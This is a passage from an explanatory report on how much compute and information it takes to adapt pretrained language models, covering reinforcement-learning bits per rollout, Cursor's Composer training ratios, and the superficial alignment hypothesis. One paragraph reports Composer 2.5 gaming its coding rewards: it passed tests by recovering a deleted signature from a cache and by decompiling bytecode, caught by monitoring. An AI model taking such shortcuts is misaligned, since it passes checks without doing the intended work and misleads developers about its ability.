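which equals one bit only when the model passes half the time. It falls to 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10% or 90%, and to 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. Tasks therefore lose most of their value as the model masters them. Cursor met this problem with its Composer 2.5 model, which came to solve most of its training tasks. As Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* and its accompanying research post explain, Cursor responded by selecting and generating harder tasks throughout the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

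Rollouts are also long. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000, so Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a rough figure for early reasoning models. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses about a million output tokens per attempt.

Applying the counting rules to these figures gives the compute per bit. Pretraining uses 6N FLOP per token, or 2N per bit at 3 bits per token. Reinforcement learning uses 8N per token, so a 10,000-token rollout that yields at most one bit uses at least 80,000N per bit, or at least 40,000 times as much as pretraining. With million-token rollouts, the factor is at least 4 million. Including attention in the count would raise both factors.

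In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning produced about 8.2 million rollouts. Their pass-or-fail rewards carry at most 8.2 million bits of information, or about one megabyte. Pretraining on 5 trillion tokens at 3 bits each provides nearly two terabytes. The reinforcement learning used 1.7% as much compute as pretraining but provided at most 0.00005% as much information.

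These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit from either kind of training. Ord argues that pretraining would have to be extremely inefficient to close the gap. If a model of roughly GPT-4's size learned as little per token in pretraining as the upper limit for million-token rollouts, it would end up with less than one bit of real information for every 100,000 parameters. That is very hard to reconcile with how much such models can recall.

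### Raw bits and useful bits

The weaker part of the argument is the step from the amount of information to its value, and Ord raises most of the objections himself. Much of the information in web text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, but whether an attempt at a task succeeded is almost always relevant to that task.

In Pang and colleagues' run, a small amount of relevant feedback raised a model's score on Seal-0, a test of answering questions from conflicting search results, from 34.2% to 50.0%. They trained for 100 steps, with 16 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, for a total of 12,800 rollouts. If each reward was only right or wrong, all the rewards together held at most 1.6 kilobytes of information. This limit of one bit per rollout leaves out the web pages the model read during its rollouts, but the trainer did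 not teach it to predict that text. A gain of this size from so little feedback makes most sense if the model already had most of what it needed.

Developers can also give partial credit. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested graded rewards on a model that writes research reports, which have no single right answer. A second language model scored each report from 0 to 4 on several criteria, seven on average, and the weighted average of those scores made up half the reward. The rest depended on format, citations and use of the search tools.

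Zhu and colleagues then changed only the source of the criteria, keeping the same questions and 75 training steps. With criteria built from the same documents as the questions, the model averaged 67.1 across three benchmarks. It averaged 64.8 with criteria written from the question alone and 63.3 with criteria written after a fresh search. All three rewards used graded scores, so the difference probably came from how well the criteria measured report quality. In a separate test that supports this explanation, they inserted false facts into 750 reports. The original scored higher than the corrupted version 94% of the time under the document-based criteria, compared with 87% under the search-based ones.

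Cursor tried a much denser signal when training Composer 2.5. Rollouts could span hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single final reward gave little indication of which step had gone wrong. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, that one error among hundreds of calls hardly affected the reward. Cursor inserted a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and measured how the hint changed the model's token probabilities. It then trained the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint. This method compares whole sets of probabilities at every token of the turn, so it can provide far more than one bit of information. Cursor doesn't say how much compute it saved.

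A reward can also reinforce methods that the developer does not want. For some synthetic tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a codebase and rewarded Composer 2.5 for rebuilding it so that the original tests passed. The model sometimes passed them by taking shortcuts. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring, which adds to the cost of adaptation but is not included in a count of training FLOP.

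Ord hypothesizes that reinforcement learning works so well, despite its poor information rate, because it builds depth in a narrow area, while pretraining builds breadth. He cites DeepMind's game-playing systems, which became superhuman at single games but transferred little from one game to another. If he's right, developers will see fewer abilities that they didn't train for as the reinforcement learning stage grows. This matters for the cheap-goals rule because developers would have to spend compute on each new area separately instead of once for all of them.

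### Reported ratios, 2025 to 2026

The supplement to DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper lists the GPU-hours used for each part of R1's training. R1-Zero, an initial model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the DeepSeek-V3 base model, took 101,000 GPU-hours. Creating fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The total was 29 times what DeepSeek had used for all of V3's original post-training.

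The other figures come from company statements that give less detail. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 puts post-training at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training used more compute than the pretraining of its base model, which Cursor does not name in the post.

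For Composer 2, the figure comes from Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, and accounts of it differ. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Robinson's post as saying that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. The quoted wording is clearer, and it implies that Cursor's further training used about three times as much compute as the base model. For Composer 2.5, which uses the same base, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning.

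| Date | Model | Adaptation counted | Ratio to pretraining | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Final model only | 1.5% | Measured GPU-hours |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Final model, R1-Zero and data | 5.3% | Measured GPU-hours |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Reinforcement learning | About 100% | Company chart |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training | Over 10% | Company statement |
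| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | All post-training | Over 100% | Company statement |
| March 2026 | Composer 2 | Continued pretraining and RL | About 300% | Employee's statement |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | Continued pretraining and RL | About 570% | Company statement |

The R1 percentages are relative to V3's 2.78 million GPU-hours of base training, including context extension. DeepSeek also measured its own training, but readers can check its totals against the number of GPUs and the length of each run, which they can't do for the company statements.

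The last two ratios include continued pretraining. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes training on a large, mostly code dataset, then on longer texts, then briefly on example coding tasks, all before reinforcement learning began. Willison (2026) quotes a Moonshot statement describing the same combination of continued pretraining and high-compute reinforcement learning. Cursor doesn't report how much compute each took. If continued pretraining took half of Composer 2.5's added compute, counting it as pretraining would lower the ratio from 5.7 to about 0.7.

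The comparison also depends on whether compute is counted in FLOP or GPU-hours. Under the 8N rule, reaching a ratio of 5.7 in FLOP with reinforcement learning alone would take more than four times as many rollout tokens as pretraining tokens. According to Digital Applied, Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the model that K2.5 extends, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so Cursor would have needed at least 66 trillion rollout tokens. Attention over very long rollouts would reduce that number. Counting in GPU-hours would also reduce it, because generation uses hardware inefficiently. With the conversion factors given earlier, a ratio of 5.7 in GPU-hours corresponds to between 0.8 and 3.8 in FLOP, assuming the same hardware for both stages and no continued pretraining.

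None of this makes the Cursor figures implausible. Even the lowest of these estimates is more than ten times R1's ratio. The 570% figure suggests that adaptation can now use about as much compute as pretraining, or more, but it is not a measurement comparable with R1's 5.3%.

Cursor also started from a base model that another company had paid to train. Cursor says Composer 2 is probably smaller than proprietary models of similar ability, so the ratio of adaptation to pretraining compute is high partly because the base took relatively little compute to pretrain. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute of Composer 2.5. If it split that compute evenly between pretraining and adaptation, the ratio would fall from 5.7 to 1.0, but adaptation would still use about six times as much compute as it did for Composer 2.5.

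### What additional compute buys

The Composer models roughly show how much performance Cursor got for its compute. CursorBench consists of coding tasks from Cursor engineers' sessions, SWE-bench Multilingual tests fixing reported bugs, and Terminal-Bench tests command-line work.

| Model | Ratio to pretraining | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
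| Composer 1 | About 5% or more | 38.0% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 (base of the next two) | None by Cursor | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | About 300% | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Newer version used | 79.8% | 69.3% |

Composer 1.5 came from the same pretrained model as Composer 1, with 20 times as much reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning took nearly all the post-training compute, Composer 1's ratio was at least about 5%. The 20-fold increase raised the Terminal-Bench score by 7.9 points. By Cursor's figures, Composer 2.5 used a little less than twice as much adaptation compute as Composer 2, and it scored 7.6 points higher. Cursor had also introduced harder tasks and the new feedback method by then, so compute explains only part of the second gain. The comparison suggests that better methods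 can raise scores as much as large increases in compute.

The gains over Kimi K2.5 were largest on the kind of work Cursor trained for. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher on CursorBench but only 8.6 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. In Moonshot's own test, Kimi scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2. This fits Ord's idea of depth without breadth, although the benchmarks all involve coding. Cursor had also trained the model in a simulated version of its editor, using the same tools as in the tests.

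Khatri and colleagues (2025) studied returns more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They found that performance on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the starting performance, A the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B the steepness. They fitted the curve to the early part of a run and used it to predict performance at up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

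Some choices of method changed the ceiling, while others, such as how the trainer normalises advantages or orders the problems, mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. A developer who compares two methods after a short run can therefore pick the worse one, because the method that improves faster at first may have the lower ceiling.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's published charts. It estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference (letting a finished model generate more text per question) takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Ord argues that developers could afford such increases only while reinforcement learning used very little compute.

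How much an increase in adaptation raises total training compute depends on the starting ratio. At R1's reported 5.3%, a tenfold increase in adaptation would have raised the total by about 45%. At Composer 2.5's reported 570%, the same increase would make the total almost nine times as large.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for 10,000 is thin. The estimate rests mainly on two charts from the launch of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In one, 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord took the second slope as half the first, which implies that the same 60-point gain needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the charts have few data points. Without rounding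 the slope to one-half, the same scores give about 4,300, so small errors in reading the charts have large effects on the estimate. Ord found that a chart for o3, OpenAI's next model, and comparisons between later models were broadly consistent with his estimate.

The slope can also change. Epoch AI cites a study in which a newer training recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's slope had doubled, the 10,000-fold increase in compute would fall to 100-fold, the same as for inference. The study used much less compute than the training of o1 or o3, so Epoch AI doesn't treat them as directly comparable. Epoch AI also suggests that OpenAI had little reason to make this stage efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

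Epoch AI's objection to the exact number seems right, but both sides agree that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. That matters more than the exact number for measuring the cost of adaptation, because the developer then pays for part of the new ability every time someone uses the model, and no training ratio includes that expense. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, so this extra cost may not last.

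### Small models trained to search

Reinforcement learning can also take little compute when developers specialise a small open model for one kind of task. Pang and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that had already gone through general training, and taught it to answer hard questions by searching the web. Supervised fine-tuning took about 240 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning about 1,536.

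On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, the starting model scored 18.3%. SFT raised the score to 55.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.6%. Reinforcement learning added more than SFT on Seal-0 (15.8 points versus 5.4) and on the text questions of GAIA, a test for general assistants (12.6 points versus 2.9). In a published comparison, the finished model beat Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro on BrowseComp by 61.6% to 59.2%, although other commercial systems scored higher.

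The training method again made a large difference. The search histories often became too long for the model's context, so the software replaced earlier parts with summaries. When Pang and colleagues trained with a standard method related to GRPO and no summaries, the BrowseComp score fell 8.5 points below its level after SFT. Adding summaries brought the score almost back to that level, and correcting how the trainer weighted the pieces of each rollout raised it to 6.1 points above.

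Zhu and colleagues estimate that their report-writing model, DeepRubric-8B, cost even less, about $1,700 in total, including $180 for access to other companies' models. They estimate that DR Tulu-8B, an earlier open model of the same size and type, cost over $30,000. It reached almost the same average score.

| Model | Stage | GPU-hours for the stage so far | Average of three benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
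| Qwen3-8B with search | Starting point | None | 40.6 |
| DeepRubric-8B | SFT | 3 | 60.8 |
| DeepRubric-8B | RL, 75 steps | 402 | 67.1 |
| DeepRubric-8B | RL, 140 steps | 750 | 68.3 |
| DR Tulu-8B | SFT | 136 | 59.9 |
| DR Tulu-8B | RL, 1,000 steps | 6,000 | 66.5 |
| DR Tulu-8B | RL, 1,900 steps | 9,700 | 68.2 |

DeepRubric's reinforcement learning used about one-thirteenth of the GPU-hours and about one-seventh of the rollouts (71,680 against 486,400). The rollout count is the better comparison because it doesn't depend on the hardware or the speed of the search tools. DeepRubric searched a local collection of documents during training, while live web searches can leave GPUs idle.

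The gain per GPU-hour fell quickly. The first 3 GPU-hours, spent imitating 200 worked examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, added 20 points. The next 402 GPU-hours added 6.3 points, and another 348 added 1.2. Training longer on the same 9,000 questions gave no benefit, but doubling both the questions and the number of steps raised the average to 69.4, so the first plateau came at least partly from having too few questions. The 3 GPU-hours exclude the compute used to train GPT-5.1 and generate the examples, just as the figure for s1 excluded its teacher's compute.

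Neither paper gives the compute used to pretrain its starting model. Olmo 3 7B's base training, which took about 244,000 H100-hours, can serve as a rough stand-in. Pang and colleagues' adaptation comes to 0.7% of that figure, DeepRubric's to 0.3% and DR Tulu's to 4%. These ratios could be off by several times because the models and processors differ. They also leave out the general post-training that the Qwen models had already received.

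### Why no single ratio describes adaptation

The curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted explains much of the spread between 0.3% and 570%. Solving it for the compute needed to make a fraction f of the possible gain gives

C = C_mid × (f / (1 − f))^(1/B).

If B is 1 and half of the possible gain takes 1% of pretraining compute, then reaching 90% of the gain takes 9% of pretraining compute, and reaching 99% takes 99%. The base model, task and method are the same in all three cases, and only the developer's performance target differs. A company competing to sell the best coding model will use compute to get much closer to the maximum gain than researchers who want a good search agent.

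A better method can reduce the compute needed to reach a given score or raise the highest score it can reach, as DeepRubric and the Composer models suggest. If that highest score is below the developer's target, more compute with the same method will not help, and there is no ratio to report. In Cursor's tests on a smaller Qwen model, more continued pretraining on code also led to higher rewards after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says that better base knowledge reliably produces a better agent. Developers can therefore use some of the compute for a goal on either pretraining or reinforcement learning.

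The cheap-goals rule depends on how much compute a given base model needs to reach a given level of performance on a given task. Once a capable small model exists, training it to be useful at web research takes very little compute. The Composer models show that developers competing for the best performance may choose to use more compute on one broad area of work than it took to pretrain the base model. They don't show that ordinary competence at coding needs that much, because Kimi K2.5 could already solve many of the same tasks before Cursor trained it.

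## How much information it takes to specify a task to a pretrained model

Adapting a model takes compute partly because the model lacks some information about the task, and partly because training has to search for that information. A compute ratio can't separate the two, so researchers have also tried to measure the missing information directly, in bits.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis and task complexity

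Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis alongside LIMA. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and alignment mainly shows it which of the many styles and formats it has already seen to use in its answers. If this is right, they wrote, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

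The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis does not specify what counts as knowledge or a capability, or how well the tuned model has to perform. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, criticizes this vagueness and argues against the claim about small example sets instead, reasoning that if that claim is false, the hypothesis is too.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague terms with a quantity. In their definition, a task T consists of the possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring answers. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length in bits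 of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

The program has to contain everything it uses. One that solves 90% of word problems would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. If the program can also read the weights θ of a pretrained model, and the weights don't count towards its length, a much shorter program may be enough. The length of the shortest one is the conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ), and the difference is the information the model holds about the task:

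I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

In these terms, the hypothesis is that C(T_δ | θ) is small for many complex tasks of practical interest, even when δ is high. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each length, without setting thresholds for "small" or "high".

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Task complexity extends this idea to distributions of inputs and to imperfect scores. No algorithm can compute either quantity in general. But the length of any program that reaches score δ is an upper bound on the task's complexity at that score, so the team searched for short programs that reach it.

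### Three ways to write a short program

Earlier researchers supported the hypothesis by adapting models with few examples, few changed parameters, or only a prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn each approach into a kind of program and measure them all in bits.

One kind of program stores training examples, compressed by arithmetic coding using the model's predictions. Arithmetic coding uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a token at 50% takes 1 bit and a token at 1% takes nearly 7. When the program runs, it decompresses the examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.

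Another kind stores a small set of trained weights that are added to the model, usually at 16 bits per parameter. The remaining kind stores a compressed prompt of worked examples, sometimes with a task description, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

In each case, the length is the combined size of the Python script and the stored examples, weights or prompt. Standard code libraries don't count toward the length. Choosing a different programming language would change every length by at most a fixed amount, but this could matter for programs of only a few thousand bits.

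The team tested the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, mostly as they were after the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and following instructions with rules that software can check, such as a ban on commas. The shortest useful programs used prompts, the best medium-length programs stored examples, and the best of the longest programs stored weights.

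### From 4,000 bits to 50 billion

With an empty prompt, none of the three pretrained models solved more than 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. For translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations.

Most of those bits are ordinary code for running a model, which takes 2,952 bits even with an empty prompt. The program for mathematics added only about 1,400 bits, the size of 175 characters of plain text. Part of the jump probably comes from showing the model what sort of answer to produce.

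| Pretrained model | Task | Program length (bits) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics | About 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | Mathematics | About 5 million | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Instruction following | About 25 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 | Mathematics | About 50 billion | 58.4% |

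Except for those of the two shortest programs, these scores are at or near the best the team could reach from pretrained weights. Raising Olmo3-32B's score from 72.2% to 78.4% took nearly 300 times as many bits, and much longer programs did not substantially improve on the higher score. From randomly initialised weights, the same methods got Olmo3-7B to only 1.1% on mathematics, compared with 67.6% from pretrained weights. On instruction following, the model reached 26.6% from random weights and 68.5% from pretrained ones. The random-weight score was perhaps higher here than on mathematics because even gibberish can satisfy a rule such as avoiding commas.

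SmolLM3's performance on mathematics levelled off only when the program reached about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Storing 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 48 billion bits, so the best program found was in effect a complete new set of weights. The true complexity is probably far lower, because a program could instead store the training data and repeat the same fine-tuning exactly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the mathematics training data at about 30 million bits, so such a program should rebuild the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length.

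Post-training makes the programs much shorter. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million for instruction following. After the developers' full post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain on either task. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score to 82.8%.

Post-training on roughly 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family and 37.5 billion for SmolLM3 had moved the missing information from the program into the weights. This data included training material for both benchmarks, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect. A short program for a post-trained model may therefore show only that its developers had already trained it on the task.

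### Objections to the hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the claim about small example sets by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral models on up to about 10,000 examples per task. Accuracy kept rising as a power of the number of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. They had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set.

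They also showed that a style-based test can hide differences in mathematical ability. A Llama-3 model solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems when fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% when fine-tuned on 1,000 GSM8K examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model's 0.24% of the time. This weakens the evidence from LIMA's human ratings, at least for tasks where correctness matters more than tone.

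Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is why their definition includes the target score. A task can take few bits to reach a good score and very many to reach an excellent one, as mathematics did for Olmo3-32B. This reconciles the two sets of results, but it means abandoning the simple claim that a few examples are enough. The new version of the hypothesis also doesn't define how short a program or how high a score must be, so almost any curve is compatible with it. The measured curves are therefore more informative than a verdict on whether the hypothesis is true.

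Lambert, who works on post-training, accepts much of this view but rejects the word "superficial". In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he argues that post-training extracts and amplifies behaviour latent in the base model. He compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the year with a new chassis and engine but gain more speed from changes during the season than from switching chassis. He cites OLMoE Instruct, whose developers raised its average evaluation score from 35 to 48 between versions while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

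For Lambert, reinforcement learning is the best evidence for elicitation, because a few thousand problems can improve a model's mathematics more than millions of supervised examples did. This training changes how the model reasons, and he thinks calling that a matter of style repeats a mistake the field made in 2023. In later course slides, he again objects to the idea that post-training changes only presentation, but concedes that it can teach new skills and that it's hard to know when a skill is entirely new. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give him the same answer as Raghavendra and colleagues, but his main complaint is about the kind of change, which a count of bits doesn't measure. A few thousand bits could switch a model from short answers to long chains of reasoning, and most users would not call that change superficial.

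*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from retraining its final linear layer alone. Retraining that layer was enough for safety and for reducing toxic output, but it left a gap on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same method to Olmo3-7B and found that it produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. They see no reason to restrict "superficial" to changes in one layer. That seems right if the question is how much information is missing, since a few numbers placed deeper in the network can do more than millions at the output.

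Each measured length is an upper bound, because a shorter program may exist. The methods also can't estimate C(T_δ), the length without any model, so they don't measure I(T_δ; θ), the information that the model supplies. The poor results from random weights suggest that this information is large, but they show only that these methods failed with those weights.

### From intrinsic dimension to 13 parameters

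The idea of counting how few numbers can specify a task is older than chatbots. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze a pretrained model's D parameters, θ₀, and trained only a short list of d numbers, z. A fixed random projection P spread those numbers over the whole network:

θ = θ₀ + P(z).

"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" defines a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of trainable parameters, d, that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, it was 207 for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases and 774 for judging whether two questions mean the same. For BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, it was 1,608 and 8,030. The 90% threshold is fairly lenient. If full fine-tuning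 scored 85% on a yes-or-no task, where a coin flip would score 50%, then 76.5% would be enough.

The trends are more important than the exact numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. The dimension fell steadily, although pretraining never used the tasks' data. It also tended to be lower for larger models. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpreted it as the length of the task's description given the pretrained model, which is close to a quantity Vergara-Browne and colleagues later defined.

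LoRA made the approach practical. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are narrow matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank r. For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the developer trains r × (d_in + d_out) parameters instead of d_in × d_out. At rank 1, the smallest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters for Llama-3.1-8B.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that in supervised fine-tuning, small adapters matched full fine-tuning until they ran out of capacity, and then learned more slowly. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit of reward per attempt, that provides at most about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter had almost ten times that many parameters. The researchers used Llama for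 this test because Qwen's pretraining data had already improved its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, a method that reduces the number of trained parameters much further. It takes the most important directions already in each weight matrix and recombines them through fixed random matrices. It trains only the weights of that mixture, which many layers can share. With 13 trained parameters, or 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning.

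The size of that gain depends on the starting score. Morris and colleagues give it as 76% in the text but 88.2% in a results table with baselines from an earlier paper. Their results on harder problems are clearer. The table below gives the same model's average scores across six mathematics tests.

| Trained parameters | Average score | Share of the full gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.3% | None |
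| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 55.2% | 100% |

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with so few parameters. On GSM8K, it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that an example answer mixes what makes it correct with irrelevant details of wording, and supervised training pushes the model to store all of it. In reinforcement learning, only the features that correlate with higher reward add up over many attempts.

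Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. The count of 13 therefore depends on Qwen's pretraining as much as on the difficulty of the task. Morris and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, think 13 parameters may be enough because the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

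An update of a few bytes can't memorise thousands of answers, so success on the training problems has to carry over to new ones to some degree. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on TinyLoRA to turn this argument into numerical guarantees about performance on new problems.

### Few bits can take much compute

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the procedure that produced it. A short program can still be hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits in 16 bytes, but nobody can find one by trying keys. Gradients and rewards make the search in training far easier than that, but the length of the result still doesn't measure the work needed to find it.

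TinyLoRA's 13 parameters hold 208 bits. Morris and colleagues trained them on all 7,500 GSM8K problems for three passes with four attempts per problem, or 90,000 rollouts. They repeated this for seven learning rates with three random seeds each, so that one result took about 1.9 million rollouts. Training fewer parameters saved little compute. A LoRA update takes at least two-thirds of the compute of a full update, as given earlier, so a reinforcement learning step that takes 8N per token with full training would still take about 6N.

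LoRA runs can be cheap if the model is small. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites Tina, a project that used LoRA and reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9.

Reinforcement learning still involves a search when the training data is a single problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, the same score as training on a set of 1,209. One of the effective problems asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The base model could already do nearly all of it, and the dataset's answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong (it should be about 12.7).

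Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers per copy, so each step used 1,024 rollouts, as many as a step on the full set. A 2,000-step run used about 2 million rollouts. The model mastered the training problem within 100 steps, but its test scores kept improving for well over a thousand more. To rank the candidate problems, the team had first trained on all 1,209 for 500 steps. Most of the other problems they tried also gave gains of around 30 points or more, so careful selection helped but was not essential.

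The problem itself supplied little of what the model gained. Training with no reward, only a term that encourages more varied output, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement, whether from one problem or the full set, to the model learning to format its answers properly. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects did better still. This transfer across subjects makes most sense if the training brings out general reasoning habits the model already had.

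As Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it, a program could store the sail problem and a reinforcement-learning script, and run the training whenever someone started it. It would be a few kilobytes long at most, but it would need about 2 million rollouts before answering its first question.

SmolLM3's 50-billion-bit program is the reverse case, produced by ordinary fine-tuning on 395,000 examples. If the examples averaged 250 tokens, one pass would cover about 100 million tokens, or 0.001% of the 8 trillion used in the first stage of SmolLM3's pretraining. The one-problem run would have taken about 17 times as much compute per model parameter, even if its rollouts averaged only 500 tokens.

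The cheap-goals rule therefore has one version about information and another about compute. The results on program length support the information version for a few tasks that pretraining had covered well. They don't establish the compute version, because a developer with a new goal still has to use compute to find the right bits. Once found, those bits take very little compute to reuse. Anyone with the same Qwen model and the TinyLoRA code could copy the 26-byte update and get the improved mathematics performance without repeating any rollouts.

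## What pretraining contributes, compared with learning a task from scratch

The adaptation ratio compares the compute used to adapt a model with the compute used to pretrain it. It leaves out the from-scratch compute, which is the amount needed to reach the same performance on a task without a pretrained model. Adapting a model with 1% of its pretraining compute is inefficient if a small network trained only on that task could do as well with half the adaptation compute. Adaptation that takes five times the pretraining compute can still be worthwhile if training from random weights would take far more, or would not work at all.

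### When shared pretraining pays for itself

Let P be the compute for pretraining, a the compute for adapting the base model to one task, and S the from-scratch cost of one task. For simplicity, suppose that a and S are the same for every task. A developer who wants models for k tasks can pretrain once and adapt k times, which takes P + ka, or train k separate models, which takes kS. Pretraining takes less compute when

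P + ka < kS, or k > P / (S − a).

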